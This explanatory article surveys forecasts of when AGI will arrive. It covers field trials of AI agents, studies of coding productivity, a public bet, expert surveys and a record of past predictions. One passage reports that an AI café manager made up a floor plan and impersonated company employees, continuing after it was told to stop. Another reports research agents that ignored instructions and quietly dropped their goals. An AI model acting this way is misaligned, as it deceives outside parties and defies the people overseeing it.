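In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, two of the researchers describe what went wrong. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. A junior researcher who gave up on the main question would be expected to tell someone. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to ask for an automated review and how long the paper could be.

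Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who wrote their own answer may undervalue a different one. It is also hard to say how a capable outsider would have done in six days. But the result agrees with METR's November finding that models couldn't yet design useful evaluations.

### A café, a shop and a village

The company Andon Labs has gone further and put AI in charge of real businesses. Wiblin reviewed the results up to early July 2026, along with two related experiments.

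| Trial | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000 at the end; the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000 |
| AI Village | Run real projects, such as charity appeals and live events | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at an event in a park |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage two baristas, suppliers and permits | Balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
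| Shop in San Francisco | Choose stock, hire staff and run the shop | Balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

Mona, the AI manager of the café, arranged electricity and broadband and got through Swedish bureaucracy. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. When it applied for outdoor seating, it made up the floor plan. To get an alcohol licence, it pretended to be an Andon Labs employee, and after the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

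The losses alone don't prove much, because most new cafés fail under human owners too, the San Francisco money went mainly on rent, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. The kinds of mistakes are better evidence. The San Francisco manager handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. In the vending simulation, models didn't stop to work out how to make the most money, which Wiblin thinks any sensible human player would do. The agents in the Kirgis study also stuck to a plan that wasn't working.

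### More code, not much more software

Companies already use AI heavily for programming, so there is better data on programming than on shops. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, batches of code changes that a developer submits for approval.

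The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for general trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company reached roughly double its earlier output in the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

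The extra work then fell to reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring so far. The researchers caution that the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Most companies would probably see a smaller gain, since this one put no limit on AI spending and its older code barely benefited.

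Developers can submit twice as many pull requests without producing twice as much useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and measured output at each stage of the work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three kinds of tool studied (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), as a multiple of output without them.

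| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a weak-link model, in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. For a single stage with equal weight on each input, the formula is:

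output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by a million raises it only to 1.26, because reviewing and releasing still take as much human work as before.

The effect on users was smaller still. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared across four large app marketplaces combined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. This is weaker evidence about ability than it sounds, because people have limited time for apps and even a perfect AI programmer couldn't change that. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be.

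The fall from 2.8 to 1.3 is more relevant. A system that could do a developer's whole job would review and release software as well as write it, so its gains wouldn't shrink so much between writing and release. But some of the shrinkage may come from company rules that require a human to sign off, which a better model alone wouldn't remove. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton told AI researchers in a talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), that the public tends to read rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. His team studies the factors beyond capability that determine whether people can use a system in practice.

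### Ten tasks and a bet

One way to stop arguing about benchmarks is to agree in advance on what would count. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
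2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from the instructions of someone who isn't an expert.
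7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses. On money alone, Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. An early forecast by 54 people on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

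A panel of judges will decide. They can count a task as done, even if nobody has tried it, if it is technically feasible with modest resources (a suggested $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort). Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

There is no official count yet. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading task, and that it couldn't do four. This year's results help with several others:

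- **New games:** GPT-6 Astra did very well on the games in ARC-AGI-3. But those are small puzzles, and in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it.
- **Checkable proofs:** The Riemann proof counts in AI's favour, but the bet asks for something different, success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.
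- **Long programs:** Agents have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), though "not perfectly", as Cotra says, and the bet demands code without bugs.
- **Discoveries:** The Riemann proof is the best candidate here too, but a mathematician steered the work.

In early December 2026, a generous judge would count three tasks: novels, new games and checkable proofs. A strict judge might count one or none. The tasks about films, obituaries and legal briefs may be close, but they require a model to reliably avoid making things up, and a few good examples can't show that it does.

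A reader complained under the original post that tasks 7, 8 and 9 go well beyond AGI, because hardly anyone could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. The complaint is fair, and it matters because, under the scoring, Brundage would lose the bet even if a system did the other seven tasks perfectly. Such a system would follow films and novels, pick up new games, write sound legal briefs and program better than most professionals, and many people would call it AGI.

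Marcus and Brundage acknowledge that the list mixes tasks for ordinary adults with tasks at the limit of human ability. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. We would learn much less from a win for Marcus, since it could mean that AI still can't follow a film or only that it can't write a great one.

### Is the gap closing?

People who expect AGI soon can answer that models are getting better at messy work too. Wiblin describes the change as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". In about a year, the typical result on the vending simulation rose from $1,000 to $10,000. Agents in the AI Village used to lose track of what they were doing and need people to rescue them. Now they mostly plan too much and do too little.

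AI systems are also making progress on longer tasks. METR's tests in February included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. OpenAI's research agents have improved too.

But models can improve at messy work while the gap stays the same or widens. Wiblin says no existing test can show which is happening, because nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of work. The vending result rose tenfold in a year, or 19-fold if we subtract the $500 that each model started with, while METR's time horizons rise about eightfold a year at their recent pace. Neither vending figure can be compared with hours of programming, so the faster growth doesn't show that messy work is catching up.

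The GitHub study comes closest to a common scale, because it follows the same work from the first line of code to the finished product. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by another 20%. The combined increase is 32% (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32), which is about the total for all three kinds of tool. Agents that work alone therefore seem to have added a lot of code but almost no finished software. But they were the newest tools in the study, which came out in May, and the company that He and colleagues followed needed most of a year to get the full benefit of its tools.

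Nearly all of these field results predate GPT-6 Astra, so some of the failures may already be out of date, as several complaints about agents from 2025 are. But METR's finding about evaluation design dates from November.

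## What do surveys and forecasters say?

Forecasts from people outside the AI laboratories put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to the middle of the century. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The rest depends on who answered, when they answered and which event they had in mind.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish in leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the latest results of that survey. The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of researchers in October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel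 Kokotajlo and others run, calculates dates with a model and then adjusts them by judgement.

| Source | When they answered | Who answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers, across both questions | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
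| FRI | April–May 2026 | Experts | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system | October 2032 |
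| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | AI matches a well-educated person at a wide range of mental tasks | Three to five years away |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Its own forecasters | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with only human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents.

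The survey asked for the year in which the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" reaches 50%, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wait until that date therefore fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey for this bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

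The sample is probably also biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey reached too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. Staff at these companies tend to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the laboratories.

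The gap between Anthropic and the public is much wider. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers say this about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they are predicting the automation of jobs in which AI already does unusually well, and their experience may be a poor guide to work on a hospital ward.

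In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers, and about three quarters of them doubted that scaling up present methods would produce AGI. Their answers were about methods rather than dates. Someone can think AGI requires a new idea and also expect that idea soon, though people often read the result as a prediction that AGI is far off.

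Many researchers do seem to think this. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 52.4% of Cybernews' respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. At least 18% of respondents must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

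Cybernews counted preprint authors, whose papers may not have been peer reviewed. With only 103 respondents, chance could shift a figure near 50% by about ten points either way. The survey is still useful as a sign of how opinion may have changed since December 2024, because few other surveys of researchers are as recent.

### Every task, but not every job

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. This sounds like much the same event, but the answers are decades apart. The 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, had 2,778 respondents and gave these dates:

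| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap at 50% is hard to make sense of, because a job consists of tasks. If machines could do every task a dentist does, better and more cheaply, they could do the dentist's job. The second event should therefore come no later than the first, or very soon after it.

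In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi notes that the researchers who ran the survey were puzzled too. He asks whether respondents really expect that, for two generations, machines will do even AI research better and more cheaply than people while some occupation still can't be automated.

Few respondents probably hold that view. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some participants got the task question and others got the occupation question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind judges, priests and nannies, and the laws and preferences that would keep people in those jobs. The question was about what would be feasible, but some respondents may have answered about what society would allow.

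The gap between the answers to the two questions narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098. A journalist who quotes only 2042 leaves out half of the result. Changing the question still moves the answer by 56 years, whereas the answer to the task question moved by only 19 years during eight years of progress in AI.

### How old is an answer from December 2024?

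AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the responses. Respondents answered before GPT-5 came out and before AI agents could finish a day's programming. They had not seen the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before.

Researchers can change their minds quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT, the date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 12 years closer. A similar change since December 2024 would bring that date to 2030, but nobody has asked the same question since.

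FRI's panel gives some idea of how far experts' views moved over part of that period, because many of the same people answered twice. They were asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but the second answers came before GPT-6 Astra, the Riemann proof and METR's report.

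### From 80% and 2050 to 40%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expected date was 2050. The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by that year.

The overall chance is lower, because the 50% applies only if AGI arrives before 2100:

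0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation works for the other dates the experts gave.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% at some point between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057.

The 40% is only rough, because FRI took the median of each answer separately, and medians across a panel do not multiply exactly. Suppose a panel has three members:

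| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **24%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own overall chances is 24%. Multiplying the medians works if ranking the panellists by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. Here Ben thinks AGI more likely than Carla does but expects it later. FRI could avoid the problem by calculating each panellist's overall chance and then taking the median.

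The definition partly explains the late date. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, so falling short in one occupation would disqualify it. A footnote in the same post instead requires AI to exceed the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard within each task but doesn't require success in every occupation.

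The panel predicted when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the system itself arrives, as the argument over Astra suggests. Questions about other people's judgements are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics showed that it had misinterpreted one such question, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

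Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. In the spring, the median expert thought AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. While the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, double the best figure when the survey began. Eight hours is another 1.4 doublings away, so a model would reach it in September 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in January 2027 if it doubles every seven.

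The panel had also been cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and a proof came about a year after the report. One early success doesn't show that 60% was a bad estimate, but together with the time horizon forecast, it is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, even on FRI's demanding definition. The suspicion is weaker for AGI than for software, since neither example involves the messy work that AI still does badly.

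The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### A date that moves away

Metaculus runs two questions on when AGI will arrive. Its forecasters choose to take part, and nobody checks their knowledge of AI. The median forecasts for both questions have moved later since December 2024, while lab leaders such as Hassabis have moved their own estimates closer.

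| Date of the forecast | "Weakly general" AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | 2 May 2027 | July 2032 |
| March 2026 | No figure | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The first question's median has moved 20 months later. This can happen even if forecasters haven't become more doubtful, because each month without a qualifying system rules out some of the early dates.

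In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. That forecast put about 42% of the probability on dates before late July 2026, when no system had yet qualified. If forecasters had only ruled out those dates, their median would have moved to early 2029. The actual median in late July 2026 was August 2028, so whatever else they learned in those 19 months seems to have brought the date forward by some months. This calculation is approximate because it assumes the same people were forecasting throughout.

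The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), sets a higher standard. According to the copy on Manifold, a prediction market, the system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation by text, image and sound with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. Another condition requires general ability with robots, so software that could do every office job would still fail. In August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from November 2027 to December 2041, so quoting "2032" alone makes the forecasters sound much surer than they are.

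Both questions also ask when somebody will have built, tested and publicly announced the system. If a company had a system that met every condition but never ran the required tests, the date would keep moving back.

### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts with a narrower milestone than AGI, the "automated coder". This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model then estimates how fast automated research would lead to AGI, which the group defines as AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

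The group originally chose a METR time horizon that an automated coder would need and calculated when models would reach it. The method depends heavily on that choice, and the forecasters doubt whether any particular horizon is right. They also disagree about whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or the doubling will accelerate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods.

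The method they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1, which is the part AI adds. If that part doubles every *d* months, then the number of months until it reaches the required level is:

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift now and *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching that uplift takes log₂(19/1) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows how far the date moves if one of his estimates changes.

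| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff's own estimate, April 2026) | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (roughly his lower limit) | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up work now. A METR study found speed-ups by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but reply that the exaggeration would have had to grow considerably during those months to explain such a steep rise. It might have grown, since enthusiasm inside a company can increase as its models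 improve.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

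Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because he chose the estimates for each method himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the group may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

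His colleagues trust the model less. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model might be missing something. Eli Lifland also expects a longer wait than the model predicts, partly because a shortage of good training data could slow progress.

### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast dates within a week of METR's report on Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that, without AI, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace. By these estimates, AI was speeding the company up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, it had judged progress to be slower than in that scenario.

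All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

That is a big change to base on one company. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed throughout that range, its own contribution could be a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. A factor of 1.2 would be much weaker evidence for 2027. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

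Others who take the METR report seriously disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. Naam thinks the project's forecasts are far too fast, because AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on the tests used in such forecasting models.

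Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecast conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments or companies slowing progress. Suppose someone thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% = 42%, so this person can agree with the project's forecast and still think a superhuman AI researcher probably won't arrive in 2027.

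## How have earlier predictions turned out?

To grade a prediction fairly, a reader needs the claim as the speaker made it, its deadline, and what had happened by then. The reader also needs to know whether the speaker has since moved the date or changed what would count as fulfilling the prediction. The second kind of change is harder to spot and can make a failed prediction look like a success.

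Huang twice declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In September he cited GPT-6 Astra, but AGI can't have arrived with Astra if it already existed in March.

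### The first fifty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985, programs could play strong chess and diagnose infections using rules supplied by doctors, but no machine could do everything an ordinary job requires. Simon's prediction also covered physical work, and machines still cannot do all the physical work that people can.

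In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. No such machine existed by 1978. Minsky denied making the remark and said the journalist, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him, so the failed prediction may have been Darrach's rather than Minsky's.

Alan Turing came closer. In 1950 he estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for human with 30% of judges. GPT-4.5 passed with 73% in March 2025, and an earlier system may have reached 30% before that, so Turing's date was at most 25 years too early.

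Famous failures may not be typical, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. This took some judgement, since "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date.

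The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of the other 33. That timeframe is convenient for predictors because it makes their work sound relevant but is unlikely to embarrass them during their careers. Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found only 12 within five years of the predictor's expected death.

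They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecast made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012. The failed predictions are therefore mostly short-range or old.

### Were the experts no better than amateurs?

The study's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree.

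The database recorded how each person had reached a prediction, but not whether that person was an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert who gave no reasons or an amateur who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala apparently took this entry to identify the experts. Darrach, the journalist, therefore counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, a leading AI theorist, did not. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had made several predictions and given reasons for only some of them.

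Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions differ considerably, so the claim that expertise makes no difference to the predicted date is wrong. Nobody can yet check whether expertise makes the date more accurate, because AGI has not arrived. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, which could explain the first row even if they have no special insight.

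The predictions still cluster, but less strongly. Across all groups, 78% of predictions were for the next 75 years. If those had been spread evenly over that period, about 16% of all predictions would have been for 10 to 25 years ahead. The actual share was 36%.

Another reason published dates lean early, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, is that optimistic predictions are more likely to get into print. Donald Michie's 1970s survey supports this. Most of the computer scientists he asked thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's database counts the whole survey as one prediction, giving it the same weight as one person's confident remark to a magazine.

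*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up on five cases, concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than experts' unaided judgement.

### Four recent misses

Today's lab leaders mostly predict AGI within a few years, so the public can check their claims much sooner. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September it had settled five and marked four as missed. The sample is biased because the site picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be the boldest.

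| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | 2021 | Radiologists still did the job, and there were more of them |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | About the end of 2025 | No such system, and Musk gave a later date |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Heavy use in programming, little elsewhere |
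| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | June to September 2025 | Well under 90% across the industry |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought his prediction was "completely obvious" and advised people to stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But his forecast was about ability, and employment could rise even if software read scans better than radiologists do, because they also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. His advice did depend on the jobs disappearing, and a hospital that had followed it would now be worse off because there is a shortage of radiologists.

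Altman's prediction is hard to prove wrong, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. He also expected them to change what companies produce. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) recalls how poorly consumer agents did in 2025. Web browsers that could act for their users struggled to catch on, and a Walmart trial of shopping inside ChatGPT had underwhelming results. Programming agents did much better. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Calling the prediction "missed" is fair for companies in general but harsh for software companies.

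### Whose code counts?

Amodei's defenders can cite Anthropic's own use of AI. Observer reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's count in May was lower, at over 80%, perhaps because it covered only code that engineers had merged into the company's software.

Amodei didn't limit his claim to Anthropic, though, and one company has little effect on the overall share. Suppose AI writes all the code at companies that employ 5% of the world's programmers and 30% of the code everywhere else. If all programmers produce the same amount of code, AI's overall share is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 30% = 33.5%. Even at Anthropic, the evidence for 90% comes from after the September deadline.

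So Amodei was wrong about the industry, and at his own company his prediction was probably too early by months rather than years. The error at his company matters more for a forecast of AGI, because a company with the best models and the keenest users shows what the technology can do. Results in the rest of the industry also depend on how slowly people adopt it.

Amodei's next deadline could cause the same argument. According to Kahn, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Observer reported him as saying that AI would handle "most" software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months. A system that does 80% of the work would meet the prediction as Observer reported it, but not as Kahn did.

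### Sceptics who were wrong

In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He gave no deadline or test, so nobody can grade it as strictly as Musk's prediction. If the title meant that models would soon stop improving, it was badly wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and models have since gone from struggling with school mathematics to solving research problems.

Marcus was closer to the truth about method. He warned that the trends linking model size to performance were generalisations from past data and might not last. Developers later turned to reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, so size alone doesn't explain the gains. But anyone who expected progress to stall in 2022, and planned for that, would have been unprepared for almost everything that followed.

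LeCun made a more specific prediction that proved wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but he believed that no text explains it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were getting his example right.

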